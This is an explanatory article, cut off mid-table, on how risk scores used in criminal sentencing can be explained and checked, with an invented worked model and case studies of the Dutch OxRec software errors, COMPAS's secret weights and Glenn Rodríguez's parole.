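# Explaining risk scores used in criminal sentencing: the whole model, the individual score, counterfactuals and uncertainty

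## Risk scores at sentencing and four ways to explain them

A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to offend again. Prison and probation services produce it with a risk instrument, a questionnaire or statistical model that turns facts about the person, such as age, past convictions and employment, into points or a probability. The practice goes back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess used statistics to forecast which prisoners in Illinois would succeed on parole. Agencies in the United States, Canada, Australia, and England and Wales now use such instruments, and the sentencing judge often receives the score.

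The judge and the defendant need to know where a risk score came from to weigh it or dispute it. In *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints* (*Information*, 2026), Jie Sun and Tao Shen proposed that risk assessments at sentencing come with four mandatory layers of explanation: a description of the whole model, an account of how this person's score arose, the changes that would have altered the score, and a statement of its uncertainty. A defendant could challenge a sentence if any of the four was missing or inadequate.

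### From the interview to the judge

The score usually appears in a presentence report, which a probation officer writes about the defendant before sentencing. Probation staff in England and Wales issued 99,006 of these reports in 2024, according to the Sentencing Academy's *Pre-Sentence Reports*. Courts there must request a report when considering prison or a community sentence, unless they think it unnecessary.

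The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) describes how officers administer COMPAS, a commercial instrument whose maker does not disclose its weights, during the presentence interview. Many of the answers do not affect the risk score and are used only in separate scales of need, such as substance abuse or schooling, which help officers plan treatment. The risk scales depend mostly on history that the person can no longer change: age at first arrest, criminal record and past failures to comply. They estimate the likelihood of an arrest within three years, with one scale for violent felonies and another for non-violent ones.

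These scores predict arrests, but police do not arrest every offender, and they arrest some groups at higher rates than others for the same conduct. *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published in 2019 by the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, gives the example of marijuana possession. Black and white Americans use the drug at similar rates, but police arrest Black Americans for possessing it far more often. The report teaches readers to ask what event any score predicts, and over what period.

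England and Wales give the officer a larger role. Under the *Probation Court Services Policy Framework* (2025) of HMPPS, the national prison and probation service, the officer writing a report reads the prosecution papers and the service's own files and interviews the defendant in private. Whatever form the report takes, the officer must calculate two scores, one for reoffending in general and one for serious reoffending. These scores are only the starting point of the risk assessment. The officer then considers the long-term and recent influences on the person's behaviour and how immediate any danger is, and assigns one of four levels of risk of serious harm, from low to very high.

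The word "high" in a report can therefore come directly from applying a fixed threshold to a score, or from the judgement of an officer who started with a score and moved away from it. Anyone explaining or challenging the label first has to find out which. The defence should at least see what the judge sees, because HMPPS tells report authors that they cannot withhold from an adult defendant any information they give the court. That rule may not cover the workings behind a score.

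Judges vary in how they use risk scores. In the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, the trial judge ruled out probation partly because the risk tools suggested the defendant was "extremely high risk to re-offend", as quoted in Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing*. Two judges in Kalamazoo County, Michigan, who received COMPAS material in almost 350 reports, told the corrections department that it had not changed their sentences and had mainly helped them fit probation conditions to the person. That pilot put the needs scales into the reports, so it is weak evidence of how risk scores affect sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk tools in criminal courts, most of it American, and found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools. Even if the average effect is modest, a score could still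 have a large effect on a particular defendant, and an explanation has to serve that defendant.

### An invented defendant and an invented model

The example that follows is invented throughout: the person, the weights and the threshold. The model estimates the chance of reconviction within two years, and it does so by adding:

log-odds = −2.0 + 0.30 per prior conviction + 0.80 if under 25 + 0.50 if unemployed + 0.60 if the person once breached supervision

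The risk category "high" starts at a probability of 0.60. The defendant is 24 and has three prior convictions. The file lists the defendant as unemployed and records one breach of supervision.

| Fact on file | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.00 |
| Three prior convictions | 0.30 each | +0.90 |
| Age 24 | 0.80 | +0.80 |
| Unemployed | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Breach of supervision | 0.60 | +0.60 |
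| **Sum (log-odds)** | | **0.80** |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.69 gives odds of 0.69/0.31, or about 2.2. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.80. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^−L) converts log-odds L back to a probability p. For the defendant, e^−0.80 is 0.449, so p is 1/1.449, or 0.69. This is above 0.60, so the defendant's risk category is high.

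Statisticians add weights on the log-odds scale because adding probabilities directly can give a total above 100%. Log-odds can take any value and always convert to a probability between 0 and 1. However, the same weight can change the probability by different amounts for different people. The 0.60 for breaching supervision raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.20 for an employed person over 25 with no prior convictions, but from 0.55 to 0.69 for the defendant, who already has the other factors. A judge who reads only that the breach "added 0.60" therefore can't tell how much it raised the defendant's probability.

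Real instruments have more inputs, but many are sums of this kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most instruments in use appear to rest on older statistical techniques rather than machine learning, and the only exception they could identify was a system at Pennsylvania's parole board. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial tool, adds up nine factors whose weights seem to come from the same kind of regression, rounded to make scoring easy. Sums like the one above are *additive models*, in which the score is the total of separate contributions, one for each factor or pair of factors.

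### Base rates, thresholds and errors

Whether a predicted probability of 0.69 is unusually high depends on the base rate, which is the share of all sentenced people who reoffend. Suppose a court sentences 100 people and 40 of them reoffend within two years, where reoffending means receiving a new conviction. The base rate is 40%, so a defendant with a probability of 0.69 is well above it. If 65 of the 100 reoffended, the same probability would be close to average. The share of correct predictions is the most natural measure of a model's success, but it can mislead when the base rate is low. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

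Now let the instrument put 30 of the 100 in the high category. Of those 30, 21 reoffend and 9 do not. The 9 are false positives, and there are two percentages to calculate from them:

- As a share of the 60 people who did not reoffend, they make up 15%. This is the false positive rate.
- As a share of the 30 people in the high category, they make up 30%.

The two figures are easy to confuse. A legislator who wants to know what share of harmless people the instrument will flag needs the 15%. The 30% is more useful to a defendant who has already been labeled. The instrument also failed to flag 19 of the 40 people who reoffended, and these are its false negatives.

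Changing the threshold changes all of these numbers. If "high" started at 0.50, perhaps 15 more people would be rated high, of whom 8 reoffend and 7 do not. The instrument would then miss 11 reoffenders instead of 19, and false positives would rise from 9 to 16. No statistic can settle which threshold is better, because the answer depends on how bad it is to lock up someone harmless compared with releasing someone who goes on to offend. Partnership on AI treated thresholds as policy choices for that reason. Sun and Shen picked theirs with a formula that treats the two errors as equally bad, and they acknowledged that this is a value judgement too.

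The label can mislead even when the threshold is sensible. In one American pretrial tool with five risk levels, only 35% of people at the highest level missed court or were rearrested before trial. A judge who took "level five of five" to mean a risk of 80% or more would have overestimated the risk by at least a factor of two.

Two further measures do not require a threshold. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Of 100 people who score 69%, as the defendant did, about 69 should reoffend. *AUC* (area under the curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Suppose two people who reoffended scored 0.70 and 0.40, and two who did not scored 0.50 and 0.20. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives four pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in three of them,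 so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A 2022 systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that AUCs for nine instruments used at sentencing ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. So given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, even a good instrument ranks them in the wrong order about one time in four.

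An instrument can do well on one of these measures and fail on the other. If every score were halved, the AUC would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but the defendant's 0.69 would become 0.345 and the high category would lose its meaning. If everyone in the 100-person court were given a score of 0.40, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the AUC would be 0.5 because the scores would not distinguish one person from another. Courts tend to hear only about ranking. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so a judge cannot tell whether "69%" means that 69 people in 100 reoffend or 45.

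### Four questions about one score

A global description should let the reader decide whether the model is fit for use in this court. It covers the model's purpose, inputs, formula and thresholds, the data used to develop it, and its test performance, but includes nothing about the individual defendant. For the invented model, it would contain the formula above, the 0.60 threshold, and error rates, calibration and AUC for the kind of people this court sentences.

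A *local explanation* shows how one person's score arose by listing how much each fact about them raised or lowered it. The table above is an example. The main use of a local explanation is to expose factual errors. If the defendant actually had a job, for instance, the total is 0.50 too high. With an additive model the breakdown is exact, because the score is the sum of the contributions. A model too complex to read directly needs a *post hoc explanation*, in which a second method approximates the model, and the approximation can be wrong in the case before the court.

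*What would have changed it?* A counterfactual explanation lists changes to the inputs that would have produced a different score or category. Without the breach, the defendant's sum falls to 0.20, the probability to 0.55, and the category is no longer high. This describes the model's arithmetic and does not show that completing supervision makes a person less dangerous by that amount. Sun and Shen think counterfactuals can also help judges, who should have less confidence in a category if a small change to a doubtful input would change it.

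An *uncertainty statement* describes how far off the score could be and which sources of error are responsible. Partnership on AI illustrated the need for one with a calibrated tool that reports a 60% probability of reoffending. The range around that estimate could be 55% to 65% or 30% to 90%, and the tool would report 60% in both cases.

The case for requiring all four explanations is that each can expose mistakes the others would not. An accurate breakdown of the defendant's 0.80 score is no help if nobody has tested the model in this county. Even a thorough validation report will not show that a clerk entered the wrong employment status. Someone who has both the breakdown and the report may still not know that the defendant's risk category depends on one line in an old supervision file.

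### Where the layers come from

In April 2019, Partnership on AI set out ten requirements for risk tools in American criminal justice and added that it did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all of them. Four of the ten anticipate most of the kinds of explanation discussed here. Tools should show how they reach their predictions, in terms that judges, lawyers and defendants can follow. They should give confidence estimates. Their designs and training data should be open to outside researchers. Defendants, counsel and judges should be able to reproduce the calculation and contest it, using an unalterable record of the individual's data. The requirements do not include counterfactuals as such, although the coalition did want users to understand how sensitive a model is to particular variables.

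The phrase "multi-layered explanations" comes from European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to assess the impact of some kinds of data processing before starting them. In a draft from September 2019, Kaminski and Malgieri argued that this assessment could supply material for explaining automated decisions. The published version, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR* (2021), calls the prevailing focus on an individual right to explanation too narrow. A summary of the related paper *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR* lists the layers as general information about the algorithm, explanations for groups, and the legal justification of individual decisions.

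Only the general information has a close counterpart in the 2026 scheme. None of the four types of explanation covers the group layer, though Sun and Shen separately ask for continuous monitoring of disparities between groups. The loss of the legal justification may matter more. A list of contributions in log-odds explains why a model produced 0.69, but the judge must still justify counting that score towards a longer sentence.

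Partnership on AI in 2019 and Sun and Shen in 2026 also disagree about which models to allow. Partnership on AI was willing to accept a complex model with a separate method to interpret it. Following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, Sun and Shen start from a presumption against this, because an explanation that captured an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must leave something out. Much then depends on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Sun and Shen trained an additive model on records from Broward County, Florida (6,172 defendants in all, with the last 1,543 held back for testing), and it reached an AUC of 0.71. The opaque models they compared it with reached 0.70 to 0.72. On this evidence, opacity added almost no accuracy, but the evidence comes from one dataset in one county, and Sun and Shen warn against using a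 model elsewhere without new local validation.

The proposal is inconsistent about how many layers it has. The abstract describes three and does not mention uncertainty, the design section treats uncertainty as part of the local explanation, and the policy section lists four. The list of what defendants should receive before sentencing includes the inputs, the category with its uncertainty, the main factors and the procedure for correcting errors, but it omits the counterfactuals and the description of the whole model, both of which the policy section makes mandatory. The abstract also describes the models as "satisfying constitutional due process requirements", a legal claim that no experiment on Florida records could confirm.

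The largest gap is that Sun and Shen ran no experiments, user studies or structured feedback sessions with judges, presentence investigators or defence lawyers. They describe their claims about usability as design objectives and say pilot studies are needed before their recommendations are adopted as established practice. They do not know whether judges would read the contributions and intervals correctly, or whether two judges would interpret the same explanation the same way. They concede that a detailed explanation could even create an illusion of precision and lead judges to trust the score more than they did before.

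## Getting and checking a description of the whole model

To check a risk instrument, a reader needs nine things from the agency that runs it or the company that sells it.

| Item | What a reader can test with it |
|---|---|
| Predicted outcome and period | Whether the score predicts rearrest or reconviction, for any offence or only violent ones, and over how long |
| Inputs and their definitions | Whether an answer in the file means what the developers meant by it |
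| Formula and weights | Whether a recalculation gives the score in the presentence report |
| Thresholds | At what probability "high" begins |
| Development sample | Whether the people behind the weights resemble the people this court sentences |
| Local validation | How well the instrument ranks people here, and how old the evidence is |
| Calibration | Whether about 30 of 100 people given 30% reoffend here |
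| Error rates by group | Whether the instrument flags harmless people in one group more often than in another |
| Version history | Which formula produced a score from 2021, and what has changed since |

The predicted outcome comes first because the other items depend on it. Many arrests never lead to a conviction, so an instrument that predicts rearrest should give the invented defendant a higher number than 0.69, even if both instruments are perfectly calibrated.

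Thresholds for risk labels can differ widely between instruments that the same agency uses. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a 2026 report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, compared two instruments that Dutch probation officers use. On the Static-99R, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending. On OxRec, which officers use for everyone, it starts at 50% for reoffending in general and 30% for violent reoffending. The software doesn't show officers the probability for the Static-99R, so they could easily read the two "high" labels as equivalent.

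The nine items are rarely in one place. For OxRec, the weights were in a journal article, a list of changed definitions was in its supplement, and the formula that actually produced the scores was in the probation service's source code.

### Four forms a description can take

The simplest form is a points table. Dividing the invented model's weights by 0.30 and rounding gives 1 point for each prior conviction, 3 for being under 25, and 2 each for unemployment and a breach of supervision. The defendant has 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10 points. If "high" starts at 9 points, this table puts every possible defendant in the same category as the original formula. The table loses some precision in the probability, because people with 10 points have probabilities between 0.69 and 0.73 under the full formula.

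Anyone can check a points table by hand. The Static-99R is a points table, and Dutch officers can see the points for each answer. The inspectorate found no errors in the software for the Static-99R or for two related sex-offence instruments, although the software doesn't combine the instruments' results, a step the manuals require.

An additive model with pairwise terms is more flexible:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

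Here b is the starting value and each x is an input. A function of one input, such as f₁, is called a *shape function*. It gives the contribution for every value of that input, and a reader can view it as a graph. In the invented model, the shape function for prior convictions is a straight line that rises by 0.30 per conviction. The one for age is a step, at 0.80 through age 24 and 0 from 25 on. So on the defendant's 25th birthday the log-odds drop from 0.80 to 0 and the probability from 0.69 to 0.50, although nothing else about them has changed. A curve fitted to real data would probably slope down gradually, and a reader who sees the graph can ask why this one drops all at once.

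A pairwise term such as f₁₂ adjusts the sum for a combination of two inputs. Suppose unemployment is a weaker sign of risk in young people than in older ones. A model could then subtract 0.30 for anyone both under 25 and unemployed, which would lower the defendant's log-odds to 0.50 and the probability to 0.62. The invented model has no such term. A description should list every pair the model uses. Ten inputs allow 45 pairs, so the model stays readable only if it uses few of them.

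If the formula is secret or too complex to read, an agency may offer a stand-in, meaning a few rules or a small formula that imitates the model's output. The important number is the share of people for whom the two agree. For the invented model, a stand-in could be the rule "high if under 25 with at least two prior convictions". This rule agrees with the model for the defendant. But it also gives "high" to a 24-year-old with two convictions, a job and no breach, whose probability under the real formula is only 0.35, and it fails to give "high" to a 40-year-old with six convictions, no job and a breach, whose probability is 0.71.

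The last form is a prose summary, such as "the instrument considers criminal history, age and social circumstances". That would still be true of the invented model if someone doubled every weight. The summary is a reasonable first page for a lay reader, but readers can't use it to check a score.

### OxRec: a public formula and faulty software

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed it from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners and published it in 2016. The three Dutch probation organisations adopted it in 2018 and used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

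OxRec mattered in practice. The software automatically put the probability and the category into the officer's report, and an officer who disagreed had to give reasons. Officers heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as a coin toss. Their final assessment matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, though nobody knows how many would have matched without it. The inspectorate also found 97 published court judgments that referred to an OxRec result.

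The inspectors compared the source code with the published formula and concluded that the service had never used OxRec correctly. They found three errors in the software and several problems with how the service had adapted the model.

| Fault | Effect | Item that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners | Risk too low for prisoners and too high for others | Formula, checked against the software's output |
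| Weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571 (general reoffending) | Risk too low for people with drug problems | Weights, checked against the source code |
| Software treated prisoners held under six months as non-prisoners | None, because of the swap | Input definitions |
| Model treated everyone as free of severe mental illness | Risk too low for people with, for example, psychosis | Inputs |
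| Definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs differed from the original ones | Not measured separately | Input definitions |
| Weights came from Swedish prisoners released by 2009 | Probably weaker predictions | Development sample and local validation |
| Neighbourhood score and income are likely proxies for ethnicity | Possible indirect discrimination | Error rates by group |

The third error moved short-term prisoners into the non-prisoner group. This did no harm only because the first error, the swap, gave that group the prisoners' formula, which was the correct one for short-term prisoners. A programmer who repaired only the swap would therefore have given them the wrong formula.

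The correct formula and weights were public, and the inspectorate described the service as transparent about its use of algorithms. Publication did not expose the errors, because nobody compared the published formula with the software. The model's developers had tested it on 15,401 Dutch people before the service adopted it, but the software errors arose later, when the service installed it. A global description should therefore include a few worked examples with the correct answers, which anyone with access to the software can run. In this case, examples for one long-term prisoner, one person who had never been in prison and one person with a drug problem would have been enough to reveal the swap and the wrong weight.

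#### How many people did the errors affect?

According to the inspectorate's press release, reposted in privacy-web.nl's *risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, about a quarter of the recommendations had a wrong risk assessment. The inspectorate's report gives lower figures, 21% for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. To get them, the inspectorate generated all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, calculated each one both correctly and as the service had done it, and counted how often the category changed. The figures are therefore not shares of real cases, because a very rare combination counts as much as a common one.

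In the simulation for general reoffending, 14.4% of combinations got a category that was too low and 6.7% got one that was too high. These figures also count the service's omission of migration background as an error. The service left the variable out because using it would have meant distinguishing directly by ethnicity, which the Dutch constitution forbids. Instead, it gave everyone 30.75% of the variable's weight, matching the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background.

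Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputed the scale of the problem in a reply quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). Fazel said that the errors were in the local software and that the developers had no part in them. Using simulated data for 100,000 people, they had found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. Fazel also said that no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have severe mental illness.

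The two estimates may be closer than they look. The inspectorate found underestimates in 75% of combinations, averaging 4.9 percentage points, and overestimates in the rest, averaging 6.2 points. The average error is about 5 points if direction is ignored, but only about 2 if underestimates and overestimates are allowed to cancel out. Fazel's quoted reply does not specify which kind of average it used, or whether it concerned general or violent reoffending. Either way, a defendant can learn little from a small average, because some errors for general reoffending exceeded 15 points.

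#### The argument over Swedish data

The inspectorate objected that OxRec relied on old data about Swedish prisoners, while the Dutch service also used it for people who had never been to prison and for suspects awaiting trial. Fazel replied that this was incorrect, because the developers had revised and adapted the model for the Netherlands and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal.

Both descriptions are partly right. The Dutch test showed that OxRec greatly overestimated reoffending, so the developers lowered everyone's predictions by a constant factor, which brought the average into line with Dutch outcomes. But the relative weight of drug use, age or a past violent conviction still came from Sweden. The adjustment also left the ranking unchanged, so it could not improve the AUC, which was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands.

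The changed definitions may explain part of the drop. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they had paid work for at least four hours a month. Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for one's children. The weight for employment was therefore estimated on one group of people and applied to another. The inspectorate proposed estimating all the weights again from Dutch records, and noted that the service had been collecting suitable data since 2018.

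The dispute over discrimination also lacked data. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister said that the score reflected socio-economic status. But the service never measured how often OxRec was wrong about people from different backgrounds. It also said that the neighbourhood score changed the probability by only 0 to 2% on average. As the inspectorate noted, this small effect makes the score hard to defend, because a likely proxy for ethnicity is permissible only if it substantially improves the predictions.

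#### After the report

The inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. They repaired the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the government sent the report to parliament. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, Van Bruggen (2026), the state secretary for justice, wrote that an earlier pause was not feasible because the service first had to prepare new working arrangements. Officers still assess the risk of reoffending, but safeguards such as a second reader have replaced the score.

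The service intends to bring OxRec back. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), it will first check the whole software implementation and investigate possible discrimination. The ministry promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

The government offered very little to people whose scores were already wrong. It regretted the errors but said no one could establish in retrospect whether they had changed an officer's advice, let alone a sentence, because the advice always rested on human judgement. When asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a heavier punishment because of the algorithm, the state secretary answered no (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*).

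That "no" is weak evidence, because nobody had looked. If the service still has the answers it entered for each person, it could put them through the correct formula and list everyone whose category changes, even though no one can rerun an officer's judgement. The people on that list who are still serving a sentence could then ask a lawyer to look at their case. The recalculation would also settle the disagreement between the inspectorate and Fazel, since it would use real people instead of simulated ones. The government does not mention such a recalculation in any of its letters.

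### COMPAS: a formula that outsiders had to guess

The inspectors could find the Dutch errors because they had both the published formula and the source code. For COMPAS, the commercial instrument used in Michigan and Wisconsin, outsiders have neither. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the weights as a trade secret. The company's guide for practitioners describes the violence scale as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of non-compliance, but it shows the letter *w* in place of each weight, so a defendant can't recalculate the score.

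Outsiders therefore tried to reconstruct the model from its output. The American newsroom ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request, matched them with criminal records, and fitted a statistical model to the scores. Its article *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues, reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for differences such as age and criminal record.

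In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argued that ProPublica's model had not handled age properly. They found that COMPAS seemed to depend on age along a curve, which did not fit the guide's simple weighted sum. Once they allowed for the curve and for criminal history, they saw little sign that race affected the score separately. But they did not have most of the questionnaire answers either, so when they found people with long records and low scores, they could not tell whether a clerk had made a mistake or COMPAS had used information they lacked. Each reconstruction simplifies COMPAS, and it is difficult to say which is closer without the real weights.

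Error rates by group don't require the formula. ProPublica compared people whom COMPAS rated medium or high with those who had a new recorded offence within two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

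ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated medium or high. Northpointe responded with the fourth row, arguing that because a medium or high rating was about equally reliable for both groups, the scores meant the same thing regardless of race.

The numbers are compatible, and arithmetic explains why. Let p be a group's base rate, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s the share of reoffenders whom the instrument flags. Then:

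false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

For Black defendants this is about 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%. For white defendants it is 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%. Alexandra Chouldechova used this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) to show that if two groups have different base rates, an imperfect instrument with the same v for both cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same miss rate for both.

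A vendor can therefore make almost any instrument look fair or unfair by reporting only one of these rates. A description should give all four rows, including the base rates. The base rates need scrutiny too, because unequal policing may account for some of the gap between 51% and 39%.

The table shows who bore the errors, and a court can consider that without knowing any of the weights in COMPAS's formula. I would not treat the table as proof that COMPAS used race, because a formula that used only age and criminal record could produce the same pattern if those inputs differed between the groups.

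### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Secrecy and complexity would be easier to accept if they made predictions more accurate. In Sun and Shen's comparison on the Broward County records, the best opaque model's AUC was only 0.01 higher than the additive model's 0.71, so it ranked one more pair in a hundred correctly. With 1,543 people in the test group, each AUC has a margin of error of nearly 0.03 either way. The margin on the differences is narrower because all the models were tested on the same people, but the comparison still gives little reason to prefer any of them on accuracy.

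Earlier work on the same county supports the same conclusion. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only age and number of prior convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

One objection is that the Broward file gives a complex model few inputs to use. ProPublica's public version has columns for age, sex, race, juvenile and adult record, the current charge, jail dates and the COMPAS scores, but none for employment, education, housing or drug use. Complex models do best with many interacting inputs, so they might predict better than simple ones on a more detailed file.

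The same list of columns can be used to check Sun and Shen's own model, which includes some inputs they call "extended". An extended input that combines existing columns, such as convictions per year of adult life, is fine, but one that describes work, schooling or drug use could not have come from the public file. Sun and Shen would need to explain its source separately, and the AUC of 0.71 would not be evidence for it until someone else could repeat the test with the same data.

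Rudin made the general case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that when the inputs are well-structured facts such as age and past convictions, many different models usually reach about the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. An agency should therefore look for a simple model before accepting an opaque one with a stand-in. Her argument allows for exceptions, but whoever wants the opaque model must show what the court gains from it.

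Vendors have two main arguments for secrecy. The first is that a company that has to publish its weights may lose customers to anyone who copies them, and then has less reason to pay for development and testing. This is a real commercial interest, but a buyer can address it with a contract to pay for development and own the result. OxRec's developers published their weights, and agencies still adopted it. The second argument is that defendants who know the weights might tailor their answers. This is a minor concern for age and criminal record, which officers can take from official files, but a greater one for questions about attitudes or friends.

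One compromise is to keep the formula secret but give an independent inspector the code, the weights and the power to publish any faults. This would have caught the Dutch errors. But defendants still couldn't recalculate their scores before sentencing, so it protects the public better than it protects them.

### A correct model with a wrong answer in the file

Suppose the invented model passes every test above, but the officer copied "unemployed" from an older report and the defendant has since found a job. Correcting the entry lowers the log-odds from 0.80 to 0.30 and the probability to 0.57, which is below the threshold for "high".

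A description of the whole model cannot reveal a wrong answer in one defendant's assessment, because one wrong answer does not visibly change error rates averaged over thousands of people. To find the mistake, the defendant needs to see the officer's answers and compare them with payslips, court records and supervision files.

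## Checking how one defendant's score was reached

Checking one person's score takes four steps: getting the answers the officer entered, comparing each answer with its source document, recomputing the score, and reading how much each fact contributed. The contributions come last because their breakdown looks equally orderly whether or not the score is correct.

### Checking the recorded answers

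The invented defendant has four answers to check.

| Recorded answer | Where to check it | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three prior convictions | Court record | A clerk counted two charges in one case as two convictions |
| Age 24 | Identity document | The instrument uses age at the offence, and the officer entered age at the interview |
| Unemployed | Payslips or a letter from an employer | The officer copied an old entry |
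| One breach of supervision | Supervision file | The file has a note about a missed appointment but no formal finding |

Checking an entry also requires knowing how the instrument defines it. Dutch officers counted volunteers as employed when they filled in OxRec, although its developers had not. A defendant who volunteers therefore needs to know which definition applies before disputing the employment entry.

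Longer questionnaires leave more room for mistakes. COMPAS has 137 items. If 1% of answers are wrong and errors are independent, about 75% of forms would have at least one error and 40% would have two or more. That is somewhat fewer than Rudin and colleagues suggested when they warned that even a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form. Each risk score also uses only a minority of the items. Judging by the subscales Rudin and colleagues list, about 28 affect the score for general reoffending, so roughly a quarter of defendants would have an error that could change it. With a four-input model, 4% would. The defence should therefore ask which answers affect the score and check those first.

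Mistakes can also make a score too low. Rudin and colleagues cite a Californian defendant with a long criminal record whom a court released before trial after someone mistyped a criminal-history entry. The defendant then murdered a bystander. That scoring system was simple and public, which makes typing errors easier to find, but someone still has to check for them.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

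Some answers have no source document because they record an opinion. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, described such a case in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). The case concerned parole and a score for misconduct in prison, but the problem would be the same at sentencing.

Glenn Rodríguez was sixteen when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, trained service dogs for veterans and taken college classes. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

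New York's version of COMPAS used two inputs for that score, the official disciplinary record and the answer to question 19, which asked the evaluator, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The evaluator had ticked "yes" for Rodríguez.

Rodríguez could see the wrong answer but not its weight, because Northpointe kept the weights secret. So he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One had the same answers except on question 19. Another, who also had a "yes", was reassessed with only that answer changed, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on the ten-point scale. Rodríguez also found that some men with violent incidents in the past two years had a "no" and a low score, so evaluators were evidently applying the question inconsistently.

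In September 2016 a rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez filed a formal grievance. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score, and the board granted him parole despite it.

Accounts differ on how much he had proved. Rudin and colleagues write that he could not show that the error had affected his score, and an account in the AI Incident Database also stresses that he didn't know the weights. But Wexler credits him with showing that the error mattered. He had good evidence that question 19 could change a score substantially, but it came from another man's file, and he could not calculate what his own score should have been.

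The prison could have settled the matter by running the assessment again with one answer changed, as it had already done for the other prisoner. That would not have revealed any of the formula's weights to Rodríguez or to Northpointe's competitors. A defendant scored by a secret formula should ask for such a rerun first, since trade secrecy is no reason to refuse it.

### Recomputing the score and reading the contributions

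Anyone with the formula can redo the invented defendant's sum, which comes to 0.80 and corresponds to a probability of 0.69. The person checking should use the published formula rather than the agency's software, because faulty software will repeat its mistake. Rerunning OxRec, for example, would have given the Dutch probation service the same wrong answer.

If the presentence report gave a probability of 0.62, the mismatch might mean that the agency is using a version with an extra term, such as the deduction of 0.30 for people who are both under 25 and unemployed. The defence should then ask for the version history.

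Once the total agrees, the contributions can be read directly from the sum. But a contribution is always a difference from some starting point, and there is more than one reasonable choice. The table in the first section measured from zero, meaning from a person aged 25 or over with a job, no convictions and no breach. Another option is the average defendant in the same court. Suppose that defendants there have two prior convictions on average, 30% are under 25, 40% are unemployed and 25% have breached supervision. The average log-odds are then

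−2.0 + (2 × 0.30) + (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.40 × 0.50) + (0.25 × 0.60) = −0.81

Subtracting each average from the defendant's own figure gives the right-hand column.

| | Measured from zero | Measured from the average defendant |
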